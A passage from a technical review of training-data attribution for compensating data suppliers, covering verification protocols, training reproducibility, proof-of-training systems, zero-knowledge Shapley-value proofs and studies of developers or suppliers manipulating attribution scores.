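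These scores can be very accurate, but not for every training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the method to a full training run of a language model with 86 million parameters, and the calculation overflowed. After a fix that limits the size of the gradients, the linear datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22. For four stretches of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.99. An honest claimant who submits such scores to the protocol may also fail, because the Verifier compares them with the best scores for random subsets. In the three-source example, halving each leave-one-out effect gives scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which have a gap of 0.08 at p = 1/2 even with the best constant.

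### When effects do not add up

Suppliers often care about a group of items, such as an artist's whole catalogue, and the obvious way to score a group is to add up its members' scores. Removing sources 1 and 2 together from the full set lowers the margin from 1.2 to −0.4. Their average effects, 1.0 and 0.6, add up to exactly this drop of 1.6, because the interaction contributes the same amount when both sources are present as when both are absent.

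Such agreement isn't guaranteed. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* proves a limit on how far the average effect of deleting k examples can differ from the sum of their individual effects. This limit grows exponentially with k. For a residual of 0.04 and p = 1/2, the limit is 0.2 × 2^(k/2), which is already 6.4 for ten examples.

The same paper uses a threshold function to show that the discrepancies can be very large. Suppose the training data contain eleven recordings of a song, and the model can reproduce the song only if it trains on at least six of them. Let f be 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. Removing any single recording from the full set doesn't change f, but removing six lowers it from 1 to 0. At p = 0.9, a recording makes a difference only when exactly five of the other ten are in the subset, so its average effect is 0.0015. Adding the scores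 of six recordings gives a predicted drop of 0.009, less than a hundredth of the actual drop of 1. At p = 1/2, the predicted drop is 1.48, which is larger than the actual one.

The protocol does not protect these suppliers at p = 0.9, because the gap is only about 0.000002 if the developer sets all eleven scores to zero. Even the correct scores would be a strange basis for payment, since they are close to zero although the model depends on most of the recordings. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) cautions that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

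Much of this problem comes from measuring behaviour as a probability. Once a model is almost certain of an answer, one more helpful example can hardly raise the probability, and losing one can hardly lower it. Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, do not level off in this way. Replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, in which each recording adds 2 to the log-odds of reproducing the song:

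| Recordings in the training data | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0.99998 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.99988 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.27 |

Removing one recording lowers the probability by about 0.0001, so the effects of six separate removals add up to about 0.0006, but removing six at once lowers it by 0.73. In log-odds, the effects do add up, since removing one recording lowers the log-odds by 2 and removing six lowers them by 12. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues use is closely related to log-odds, which may explain why their scores add up so well.

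Parties to a payment scheme therefore have a good reason to define f as log-odds or a margin. But the proof of the protocol requires f to stay within fixed limits, and its error terms grow with the square of those limits. The parties would have to cap the log-odds, and the effects would level off again beyond the cap.

Training examples can still interact when their effects are measured in log-odds. For instance, near-duplicates can replace one another, so removing all of them usually has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples in a group. The correction depends on how similarly the two examples shift the model's parameters and on the curvature of the measured behaviour in those directions.

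They tested the correction on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model, and compared the estimates with actual retraining. In the harder cases, the ordinary sum of influences had a rank correlation close to zero with the retraining results. The correction improved the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) also scores groups directly, by how much less certain a prediction becomes without the group. This score doesn't show whether the data helped or harmed the prediction, so it is unsuitable on its own for deciding payment. The protocol can't check either kind of group score, because it only covers predictors that add up one score per example.

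Contributors who suspect the developer underpaid them all can still combine their data for a paired test. If the developer set the scores of 1,000 equal contributors to zero, the auditor can include or exclude all 1,000 together. If their effects are additive, the combined effect is 1,000 times as large and the test needs one-millionth as many pairs. Even at the CIFAR-10 noise level, a single pair would usually reveal a clear difference. At p = 1/2, interactions between two members cancel out, as they did for sources 1 and 2, but interactions among three or more may not. A large difference therefore shows that the group mattered, but not how to divide the credit among its members.

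## Confirming that the returned models were trained as asked

The spot checks in the interactive protocol work only if the Verifier can tell whether two training runs with the same data and seed produced the same model. Karchmer and colleagues leave this equivalence check to the parties. If training is fully deterministic, the Verifier can compare the weights or short hashes of them. Otherwise, they suggest checking that the two models' outputs on a test set, or their final losses, match within some tolerance. Their proof that an honest Prover passes assumes deterministic training, but training on graphics processors (GPUs) is not deterministic by default.

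### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded to −65,504 because the format cannot represent it, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

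A GPU splits each long sum among many threads. Some operations add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so even one machine can produce different results on two runs. GPU models also differ in how their circuits order and round the additions. Badash and colleagues ran the same small multiplication on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 0.002, but the L40S returned 0, while the A100 returned 0.0020.

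Training magnifies such differences because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, add that a retrained model can get examples wrong that the earlier model got right. This is a serious problem for attribution because f often measures behaviour on one example.

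Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the order of all operations. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this can work on a given platform and software release, but it usually doesn't guarantee identical results on another type of GPU or software version. Yang and colleagues warn that even a driver update can change the results. The parties would therefore have to specify the GPU model, the driver and all software versions in the training recipe.

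Repeatable training is also slower. Yang and colleagues report a loss of speed of up to 20 per cent for matrix multiplication, and *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports a loss of up to 37.9 per cent for the backward pass of the attention layers in transformer training. These slowdowns may be shrinking. Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end, with matrix multiplication that is in most cases at least as fast as the standard method.

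An auditor with different hardware can sometimes imitate the developer's. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs order and round additions, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. For this step, the auditor only needs to know which GPU the developer used, and the developer doesn't have to change anything. An ordinary processor is much slower at this work, though, and the auditor must also reproduce every other operation in the training run.

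If the parties achieve exact repeatability, the equivalence check becomes trivial. The Prover can send the models' outputs instead of the models, and the Verifier can require an exact match on the runs it repeats.

### Strict and loose checks

If training can't be repeated exactly, the Verifier has to choose how large a difference to accept between the returned model and the retrained one. A strict check will sometimes reject honest runs, and the protocol rejects the whole claim after a single failed spot check. For an honest Prover to have a 95 per cent chance of passing 300 spot checks, the check can reject at most about one honest run in 5,800.

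The Verifier could allow a few failures but would then need more checks. If 0.4 per cent of honest runs fail, for example, catching a Prover who falsifies 1 per cent of the models would take about 1,000 spot checks, with up to seven failures allowed, compared with 300 if honest runs never failed.

Comparing accuracy on a test set is far too loose a check to keep out false models. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier for 10,000 steps and tampered with the gradients in some of those steps to change its answers on ten chosen images. The model got all ten wrong, but its accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent, so a Verifier who compared accuracies would have accepted it.

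The Verifier can instead compare f itself, but even a small tolerance is dangerous because a dishonest Prover can use it on every run. In the three-source example, the developer who submits halved scores has to lower the estimate of h(0.1) by about 0.003. The margins have an average size of 0.5, so shifting both outputs in each pair by a small amount t, in whichever direction reduces their product, lowers the average product by about t. A tolerance of 0.003 is therefore enough for the fraud to succeed, even though it is small compared with the margins' range of −0.6 to 1.2. Spot checks would never reveal the fraud, because every returned output is within the tolerance.

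Honest runs may differ by much more than that. If rounding differences make two runs diverge as much as different seeds do, and the noise is as strong as Vary and colleagues found for the median CIFAR-10 question, the margins from two honest runs in this example typically differ by about 1.6, so a tolerance wide enough to accept both would accept almost any margin.

Unrepeatable training also lets the Prover cheat by repeating a run with the prescribed data and seed and returning whichever result suits it better. No comparison of models can detect this, because each returned model was trained with the agreed recipe. At the same noise level and ρ = 0.1, the Prover would have to do this for only about one pair in 200 to get the halved scores accepted.

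### Training noise in the final comparison

Seeds also affect the last step of the protocol, where the Verifier compares the prediction error with the residual. The seed variance cancels only if the Verifier estimates both quantities in the same way, squaring a single run's output for h(1) and a single run's error for the prediction error. Karchmer and colleagues don't analyse what happens when the estimation methods differ, but it follows from the formulas for the two quantities.

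A Verifier might try to improve its estimate of h(1) by training two models with different seeds on the same subset and multiplying their outputs. This removes seed noise from the residual but leaves it in the prediction error, so an honest Prover may fail. The table below shows the estimated gap in the three-source example for a seed variance of 0.1. This variance is about a quarter of the variance due to the choice of subset, close to the ratio Vary and colleagues found when fine-tuning BERT.

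| Estimate of h(1) | Estimate of the prediction error | Estimated gap, best scores | Estimated gap, halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| square of one run | square of one run | 0 | 0.0875 |
| product of two runs | square of one run | 0.1 | 0.1875 |
| square of one run | product of two runs | −0.1 | −0.0125 |
| product of two runs | product of two runs | 0 | 0.0875 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the Verifier accepts an estimated gap of up to 0.025. It rejects the best possible scores if it multiplies only for h(1), and it accepts the halved scores if it multiplies only for the prediction error.

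Squaring in both places takes fewer runs, but the noise cancels only if the Prover's runs are as noisy as the Verifier's. If the Prover's hardware adds extra noise with a variance of 0.07, the estimated residual rises by 0.07, which is enough to get the halved scores accepted. Multiplying in both places removes this advantage, so it is safer if the parties can't make training repeatable.

Using one seed for all runs would probably not remove the noise. If adding a single example changes the course of training, the output still jumps unpredictably from one subset to the next. Adding up separate scores can't predict these jumps, so they count as interactions and raise the residual.

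So far the target has been the average output over seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the whole distributions of models trained with and without an example. They also measure influence by the change in the output's variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found examples whose removal changes the variance a lot but the average very little, and retraining confirmed this.

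A supplier of such examples could get a score near zero even though its data made the model's answer reliable. The protocol can check claims about the variance if the parties redefine f as half the squared difference between the outputs of two runs with different seeds, because the average of this quantity is the variance. Computing each value of f then takes two runs. The Wasserstein distance is not an average of this kind, so a claim about it would need a different check.

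### Proof of training data

An auditor can check a training run in short pieces, before rounding differences grow, instead of comparing final models. The trainer has to keep a record of the run that it cannot change afterwards.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this problem Proof-of-Training-Data. In their scheme, the Prover hands over a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The Verifier picks a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next, repeats the training for each, and measures how far its result is from the reported checkpoint. It divides this distance by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is small enough.

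The Verifier can repeat only a few segments, so a Prover who falsifies a modest share of the checkpoints may escape detection. Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less compute and covers every segment. Language models temporarily overfit to the text they have just seen, so their loss on it drops relative to their loss on comparable text they haven't trained on. If the drop doesn't appear at the checkpoint right after a segment, the model probably didn't train on that segment. The Verifier can also use a small sample of the data to estimate an upper limit on the share of a segment that the Prover secretly skipped.

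A dishonest Prover might also choose starting weights or a data order with which false data would produce the same final model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the dataset, so that changing the data also changes the starting weights and the order.

The version of these tests that needs the least computation adds 1.3 per cent to that of the original run. Choi and colleagues say that their methods are not provably robust, and that a check using little computation will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. This is a severe limitation in a royalty dispute, since one supplier's songs may be a tiny part of the data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, compared the memorisation test with their own method and found that the memorisation test also cannot reliably detect undeclared additions.

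### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have the trainer produce a certificate, called a witness, while the model trains. For every update, a recording program stores fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the optimiser's internal state, and the batch of data. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and is signed with a single-use key, so inserting, removing or altering a record later would break the chain.

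Hashing billions of weights at every update would take too long, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower fixed matrix and hashes the smaller result. A trainer could look for changes to the weights that leave this hash the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change has to affect many weights at once. Comparing even one randomly chosen weight is then likely to reveal it.

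The fingerprints show that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, but not that the update itself followed the declared procedure. To check that, the program repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. It decides whether to repeat an update only after the trainer has committed to the result, so the trainer cannot cheat only on the updates that will go unchecked. The program repeats the updates on the trainer's own hardware with the same compiled code, which largely avoids discrepancies caused by using different GPUs. The verifier does no training and can check the certificate on a single processor core.

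The certificate supports inclusion queries, which check whether a given sample was part of the training data, and exclusion queries, which check whether it was absent. The program stores a fingerprint of every stretch of text of a certain length, so anyone who has a sample can compute its fingerprints and look for them in the certificate.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, whose training they split across two GPUs, the certificate made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with a 100-million-parameter model, the system detected random changes to the weights almost every time. Liu and Sharma also tried to optimise a model to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint, but found no way to do so without spoiling its behaviour on the training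 text.

The chance of catching false updates depends on how many there are. If a trainer uses undeclared data in 300 updates, replaying 1 per cent of all updates has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, but the chance falls to 1 per cent if the trainer does so in only one update. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the amount of data is large enough to poison a model, but a single supplier may have contributed less than that.

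The largest assumption is about the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machine even though the trainer may be dishonest. The security proof relies on a cryptographic guarantee that this program ran unmodified. The practical version saves time by using obfuscated code instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge its output, extract its secrets or modify it unnoticed. A company with millions at stake in a payment dispute would have a strong reason to try. The verifier must also know the starting weights and register every attempt, or the trainer could restart the run until the random replays missed the false updates. Registration would also prevent a Prover in the attribution protocol from repeating a run and choosing the result it prefers.

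In that protocol, a certificate for each returned model could replace the spot checks. Replaying 1 per cent of the updates in every run takes as much computation as repeating 1 per cent of the runs in full. Replaying updates is much better at catching a model that is false throughout, because many of its updates are false. But if the Prover falsifies only one late update to shift the answer to one question, either method has a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

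### Outsourced training and secure hardware

OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, addresses a related problem, in which a customer pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and publishes their hashes on a blockchain. A committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals on its own GPUs, which may differ from the provider's.

The committee decides whether two results match by comparing the gradients of the loss at their end points. Su and colleagues measured how much honest runs differ on ten types of GPU, then set the limit at three times that level. Even without this safety factor, the check rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps. With the safety factor, it rejected 1.1 per cent in the worst case, where they reused a limit from one dataset on another.

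Earlier methods compared the weights, which works much less well over long intervals because even honest training then produces larger differences, and the check has to tolerate them. Su and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of each check and let it push the model towards wrong answers as hard as the check allowed.

| Steps per interval | Successful attacks, weight comparison (language model) | Successful attacks, weight comparison (image classifier) | Successful attacks, OVIG (both) |
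|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These attacks were a demanding test because they targeted questions on which the model was nearly undecided. But the limit was measured rather than proved, and Su and colleagues caution that it may fail after large changes to the model or hardware. OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the threat of losing a deposit deters the provider. Music suppliers may not accept that the committee sees the training data.

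Jin, Zhang and colleagues (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) keep the model's weights secret from the customer with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, even if the machine's owner is dishonest. A large model doesn't fit inside, so they divide the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps each. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Later the customer picks blocks at random, and the secure hardware recomputes them within a tolerance. If the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten has about a 65 per cent chance of revealing it.

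*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work in a similar way for training that protects the privacy of individual records. This division may not be necessary on newer GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the protected area can extend to the GPUs and the links between them, so a developer could run the entire training inside it. The small CIFAR-10 networks each fit easily on one GPU, so this may be the simplest way to certify the Prover's runs. The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to attack.

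Zero-knowledge proofs show cryptographically that a computation was correct, without revealing anything else about its inputs or requiring trust in hardware. Checking such a proof usually takes far less work than the computation itself (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), but producing it takes much more. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters, and consider this too slow. If each of the Prover's 6,000 runs had 1,000 updates, the proofs would take up to about 70 days, while the training itself takes 28 hours on one A100.

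The overhead is even greater for language models. Jin and colleagues report that proving a single word fragment generated by a model with 13 billion parameters takes up to 15 extra minutes, and generating text is much easier to prove than training. Badash and colleagues add that these proofs require a deterministic computation, so the order of operations must still be fixed.

| Method | Who recomputes what | Reported cost | What the auditor has to trust |
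|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | the auditor, a few segments | from 1.3% of the training computation | heuristic tests without a proof |
| Liu and Sharma | a program on the trainer's machine, 1% of updates | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | that the trainer cannot tamper with the program |
| Su and colleagues | a committee, 5% of intervals | 14.3% more computation | an honest majority and a measured limit |
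| Jin and colleagues | secure hardware, random blocks | 11–36% more training time for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | the secure hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | nobody | just under a second per update at 10 million parameters | cryptographic assumptions |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the one for Su and colleagues is for fine-tuning a single layer with 25 million parameters and does not include measuring the honest differences. The method of Jin and colleagues also needs between 131 and 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples with these two models.

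### What a record adds to an influence claim

A training record can confirm that the deployed model came from the stated data and recipe, which the interactive protocol does not check. The parties are then at least arguing about the right training set.

An exclusion query can also settle some disputes without any scores. If a song was never in the training data, removing it could not have changed the model, so a claim that it had no influence is correct. But the query finds only exact matches. It would miss a cover version or a re-encoded recording, which has different fingerprints, and the model may have learned the same melody from it. The record must go back to random starting weights, because if it covers only fine-tuning, the song may have been in the original model's training data.

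An inclusion query shows only that the developer used the song, not that the song changed how the model behaves. In the three-source example, the record would look the same whether the score of source 3 were 0.1, zero or negative. Finding out which requires an estimate of how the model would have behaved without source 3, and the record doesn't contain a model trained without it.

Some payment rules don't require that estimate. Under STIM's fallback rule, payment depends only on how the works were used in training, so suppliers could check it from a training record alone.

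## Proofs of correct scoring, and manipulation they do not catch

If a contract prescribes a scoring formula, suppliers can ask the developer to prove that it ran this formula on their data. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the data, and the auditor doesn't have to train any models. But the proof only guarantees that the calculation is correct. The formula may still predict the model's behaviour badly, and developers and suppliers can shift the scores by changing the inputs to the calculation.

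### Shapley values

ZK-Value and ZK-DaVal, two proof systems published in 2026, both compute versions of the Shapley value, the standard way to divide a payment among data suppliers. Let u(S) be the worth of a set S of training examples, for instance the accuracy of a model trained on them. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ u(S with i) − u(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of examples in S. If the examples arrive in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that i adds on arrival.

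In the three-source example, the Shapley values are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Shapley values always add up to the difference between training on all the sources and training on none, which here is 1.8. In this example they are also exactly twice the best scores at p = 1/2, because no interaction involves more than two sources. Larger interactions break this match. In the example where a model needs source 1 or 2 and also source 3 or 4, each Shapley value is 1/4, but twice the best score is 3/8.

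Computing Shapley values exactly would require a trained model for every subset, so practical systems replace the model with something simpler.

### How ZK-Value works

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-VALUE*, describe a marketplace in which hospitals sell patient data to a drug company. An operator runs the sale, takes a fee and divides the buyer's $1 million payment among the hospitals according to the Shapley value of their data. If the operator moves 5 per cent of the money from a small rural hospital to a large client, nobody can prove it, because recomputing the scores would require all the patient records.

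In their system, each hospital publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its data without revealing them. The buyer does the same for the test cases that represent its task. The hospitals and the buyer then send their actual data to the operator, who computes the scores and a single proof. The operator therefore sees the data, but the proof does not reveal them to the auditor or the other hospitals. Each hospital receives only its own scores. Anyone can check the proof, whereas the interactive protocol convinces only the Verifier who takes part.

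Instead of training the buyer's model, the operator scores the data by their usefulness to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar training examples. This classifier needs no training, and each example affects only the cases close to it. For one test case, the sum over all subsets simplifies to a formula that requires only the training examples sorted by their distance from it.

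Proving all those distances and sorting steps is still slow, so ZK-Value uses buckets instead. A random hash function assigns every example to a bucket, and similar examples often land in the same one. For a given test case, u(S) is the share of correct labels among the members of S in that case's bucket, or zero if there are none. Suppose the bucket holds M training examples (at least two), of which M⁺ have the correct label, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. An example in the bucket then has the Shapley value

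H/M − (M⁺ − 1)(H − 1) / (M(M − 1)) if its label is correct, and

−M⁺(H − 1) / (M(M − 1)) if it is wrong.

Examples in other buckets get zero. If a bucket has two examples with correct labels and one with a wrong label, the first two get 0.472 each and the third gets −0.278. These values add up to 2/3, the share of correct labels in the bucket. The final score averages over all test cases and several independent hash functions.

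Apart from the hashing, this calculation is mostly counting, which is relatively easy to prove. The proof shows that the operator hashed the committed data and counted the buckets correctly, and applied the formula and averaging as agreed.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested ZK-Value on a 64-core server with 256 gigabytes of memory. Seven of their datasets nominally have 10,000 records, but they cut each to a power of two and so used at most 8,192. They compared ZK-Value with two more direct designs. One proves ordinary nearest-neighbour Shapley values, and the other proves the bucket method but records every pair of training example and test case separately.

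| System | Datasets completed | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-Value | 7 of 7 | 11–135 s | 0.7–1.4 s | 423–680 MB |
| Bucket method, pair by pair | 6 of 7 | 302–735 s | 2.5–9.6 s | 742–958 MB |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour values | 4 of 7 | 158–280 s | 3.7–5.7 s | 1,389–1,515 MB |

The two direct designs failed to complete some datasets because they ran out of memory. ZK-Value's proofs are quick to check but large. Downloading a 500-megabyte proof at 100 megabits per second takes 40 seconds, much longer than checking it.

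For CIFAR-10, after a pretrained network reduced each image to 768 numbers, the proof took 38 minutes to produce and less than five seconds to check. The Verifier in the interactive protocol would need about three hours on an A100 for the same dataset, even at a tolerance of 0.1 and with all constants set to one.

To test the scores, Wang, Ma and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the training examples and checked whether these scored low. They measured the chance that a corrupted example scores below an intact one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With flipped labels, the results ranged from 0.62 to 0.998 and were within 0.033 of those for ordinary nearest-neighbour Shapley values. The researchers state the same 0.033 limit for examples with distorted features, but their results there ranged from 0.076 worse to 0.156 better. Finding corrupted examples does not show that the scores predict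 how a retrained model would behave, and they did not test this.

### Tying the proof to training

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ZK-DaVal. The system computes Gradient Shapley scores, which credit training examples according to the gradients that arise during training. Its proof covers both the training steps and the scores, so a seller can show that a score is consistent with its private data and the buyer's model without revealing either. Liu and colleagues tested the system on two small image classifiers, LeNet-5 and VGG-11.

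Covering the training makes the proof much slower. Wang, Ma and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same system, which they call ZK-DV. They say its largest reported test had 256 training examples, and the proof took about 50 minutes for each seller.

### Correct computation or good predictions

Karchmer and colleagues considered proofs of computation for their problem and rejected them for two reasons. They argue that producing the proof would overburden a Prover who may already be at the limit of its computing power. They also object that such a proof shows only that the Prover carried out a particular computation, and generally can't guarantee that the scores are close to the best ones.

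Whether the first objection holds depends on the scoring formula. On the seven datasets above, generating ZK-Value's proofs took 23 to 173 times as long as computing the scores, but computing the scores took less than a second. The objection is still convincing for scores based on retraining, because proving the training runs takes far longer than doing them.

The second objection clearly applies to ZK-Value. Its scores don't depend on the model that the buyer eventually trains, so they would be the same even if that model ignored half of the data. Correctly computed scores can also be poor. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested Gradient Shapley, the kind of score that ZK-DaVal proves, and found that it was essentially guessing when used to find examples with distorted features. Its results were between 0.495 and 0.519 on all twelve datasets, yet a valid proof would have certified the scores that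 produced them.

However, a proof of computation can support a claim about predictions if the formula has a known error. Ordinary regression on enough random subsets gives scores with a small gap, so a proof that the developer ran this regression would show that the gap is probably small, provided the developer could not choose the subsets. At present the proof would take far too long to compute, but faster proof systems could solve this.

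Proofs of computation also protect each supplier's score, an advantage that Karchmer and colleagues don't discuss. A developer who has to prove its scores can't change even one of them after computing it, whereas the interactive protocol can miss a change to a single small score.

Which check is better therefore depends on what the parties dispute. If the contract requires payment according to a formula, a proof of computation establishes whether the developer complied, while the interactive protocol may reject a developer who did. If the developer claims that certain data influenced the model's behaviour, the proof is not enough, and someone has to compare the scores with retrained models.

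Choosing the formula is difficult. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods for language models on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. A developer could therefore try several methods and present the one that suits it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could do this even after other methods had given negative results. A proof would not reveal the discarded attempts, so the parties should fix the formula before anyone computes a score.

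### Developers who change the model

The developer has some control over the scores even when the formula is fixed, because influence functions and similar methods take the trained model as an input. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies a developer who wants to favour one training example, perhaps because its supplier is a partner. The developer does not change the training data and computes the scores correctly, but delivers a slightly different model in which that example has a high score.

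The researchers used linear classifiers on image features from a pretrained network. For each of three datasets, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to bring each one to first place in the influence ranking while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. This worked for 64 per cent of the chosen images in CIFAR-10, 74 per cent in Caltech-101 and 88 per cent in Oxford-IIIT Pet. Giving the chosen image more weight in training never brought one to first place.

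Yadav and colleagues suggest that this is possible because many models have nearly the same accuracy but different influential examples. However, they prove that some datasets contain an example that would not rank near the top under any logistic regression model. The favoured images also tended to fall in the ranking when the scores were computed for test images not used in the manipulation. An auditor can therefore make this manipulation less effective by choosing the test examples after the developer has committed to the model.

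The same weakness affects uses other than payment. Some developers use influence scores to reweight their training data to make the next model treat groups more equally. In tests on three standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending, Yadav and colleagues changed the first model without changing its accuracy, and this altered the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions in the next model by up to 16 per cent.

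All of these scores would pass verification if the proof covered only the scoring, because the developer applied the formula correctly to the model it supplied. Yadav and colleagues suggest defending against this with a zero-knowledge proof of the training run, which would expose the switch. They also suggest checking whether the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as influence functions require.

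### Suppliers who change their data

Suppliers also have reasons to influence the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who regularly updates a model with new data. For each test question, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores. One supplier makes small changes to genuine examples before handing them over, hoping to earn more.

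The supplier in these experiments never saw the training set, the model's weights or anyone's scores. In one version, it could only query the previous model. Its share of the payments still rose in all five tests.

| Model | Training data | Supplier's share of payments, original data | Supplier's share, altered data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 0.98% | 6.31% | 6.4-fold |
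| Small convolutional network | MNIST | 1.12% | 6.68% | 6.0-fold |
| NanoGPT | Shakespeare | 0.35% | 0.92% | 2.6-fold |
| Small neural network | Digits | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.9-fold |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.9-fold |

Altering the data raised the supplier's compensation to between 185 and 643 per cent of its former level. In another version, where the supplier knew what kind of data the developer used and how the developer trained its models, compensation rose to between 206 and 456 per cent of its former level.

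The lowest figures are less certain than the highest. As a control, Wang, Deng and colleagues made random changes of the same size. These had almost no effect in the two MNIST tests, but raised the share for ResNet-18 from 0.95 to 1.25 per cent, over a third of the increase in the table. The payment rule may also exaggerate the effect. A supplier earns nothing for the example in 101st place, so a small rise in score can make a large difference to its income.

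*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. One of ten participants tried to inflate its measured contribution. It had ranked last, but in nine combinations of dataset and model it moved up to between second and seventh place. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its share of the credit rose from 5 to 17 per cent. The shared model's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and improved in three cases. A standard filter for unusual updates almost never caught the participant.

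The two earlier methods, by Wang, Deng and colleagues, worked less well than the new one when Gao and colleagues adapted them to this setting. One raised a last-place participant only to sixth and the other only to eighth, while the new method raised it to fourth. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little from any of the three methods.

The newer study uses networks larger than a linear classifier, but they are still small image models. The only language model in the three manipulation studies is NanoGPT, trained on a few thousand passages of Shakespeare. The studies show that manipulation is a real danger, but they are a poor guide to how much a supplier could gain this way from a commercial song generator.

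There is also some work on defences. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) proves limits on how far gradient-based scores can move when the distribution of the data shifts. It also shows that the stability of an example's score depends on its self-influence, which is the example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Developers already use self-influence to find suspicious data, so they could check the examples it flags more closely before paying for them.

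### Suppliers who use several names

A supplier can also gain without altering any data, by registering more than one account. Burnat and Davidson (2026) give an example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. A model is worth 1 if it trains on data from both suppliers, A and B, and 0 otherwise, so each supplier has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three parts, each account has a Shapley value of 1/3, and A collects 2/3. With k accounts, A would collect k/(k + 1).

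This example proves that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also ensure that suppliers never gain by splitting their data. The example is plausible, because A could supply translations and put the original texts in one account and the translated texts in the other.

Attribution scores at p = 1/2 may have the same problem, depending on the payment rule. Before the split, A and B each have a score of 1/4. Afterwards each of the three accounts has a score of 1/8, so A's total is still 1/4, and with more accounts it would fall. (Burnat and Davidson derive this for the Banzhaf value, which is twice the score.) If the developer pays a fixed rate per unit of score, A gains nothing by splitting. But if the suppliers share a fixed pool, A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as it does with Shapley values.

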